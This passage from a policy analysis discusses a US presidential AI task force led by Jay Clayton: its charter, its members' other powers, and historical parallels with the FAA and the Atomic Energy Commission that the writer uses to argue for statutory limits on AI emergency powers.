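Under its charter, as the Wall Street Journal described it, the group is to review AI risks and how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, and to recommend how to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". It has 120 days to report, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton had already ruled out a pause in an interview on 30 September, and said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence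 Force'*.

The force looks harmless on the four questions. It had no legal trigger, it took nothing, and the next president could dissolve it in a day. It can't issue a rated order or an export-control letter.

Its members have considerable power in their other jobs, however. Michael wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's supply chain label. Bessent's department runs most sanctions under IEEPA, and Ferguson's commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers. In early 2026 a company that refused the Pentagon mostly had to worry about the Pentagon, until the president brought in the other agencies. With a standing group, officials could agree on a joint response before the company had heard of the problem. This might make government more consistent and less likely to improvise, but it might also make refusal much riskier for companies.

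The choice of an intelligence chief also matters because much of what the group learns about AI threats will probably be secret, as much of the atomic programme was. Members of Congress who want to question an order would again depend on officials for the evidence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says that the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, but consultation alone would not give them the evidence or a vote.

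Clayton compared the job to aviation, where he said the government had promoted both the industry and its safety. Congress later concluded that this was a mistake, and in 1996, after a crash in the Florida Everglades killed 110 people, it removed the duty to promote air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate. It had already broken up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, largely because the commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Super Intelligence Force has the same two jobs, and Trump's announcement put American leadership first.

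If a serious AI incident happened now, this group would probably advise the president on which powers to use, with no statute defining an emergency, setting how long an order may last or specifying whom to inform. Congress could set those rules in an ordinary bill while the force is still writing its report. Most of the cases that ended well had either such limits or somebody outside the government strong enough to impose them.
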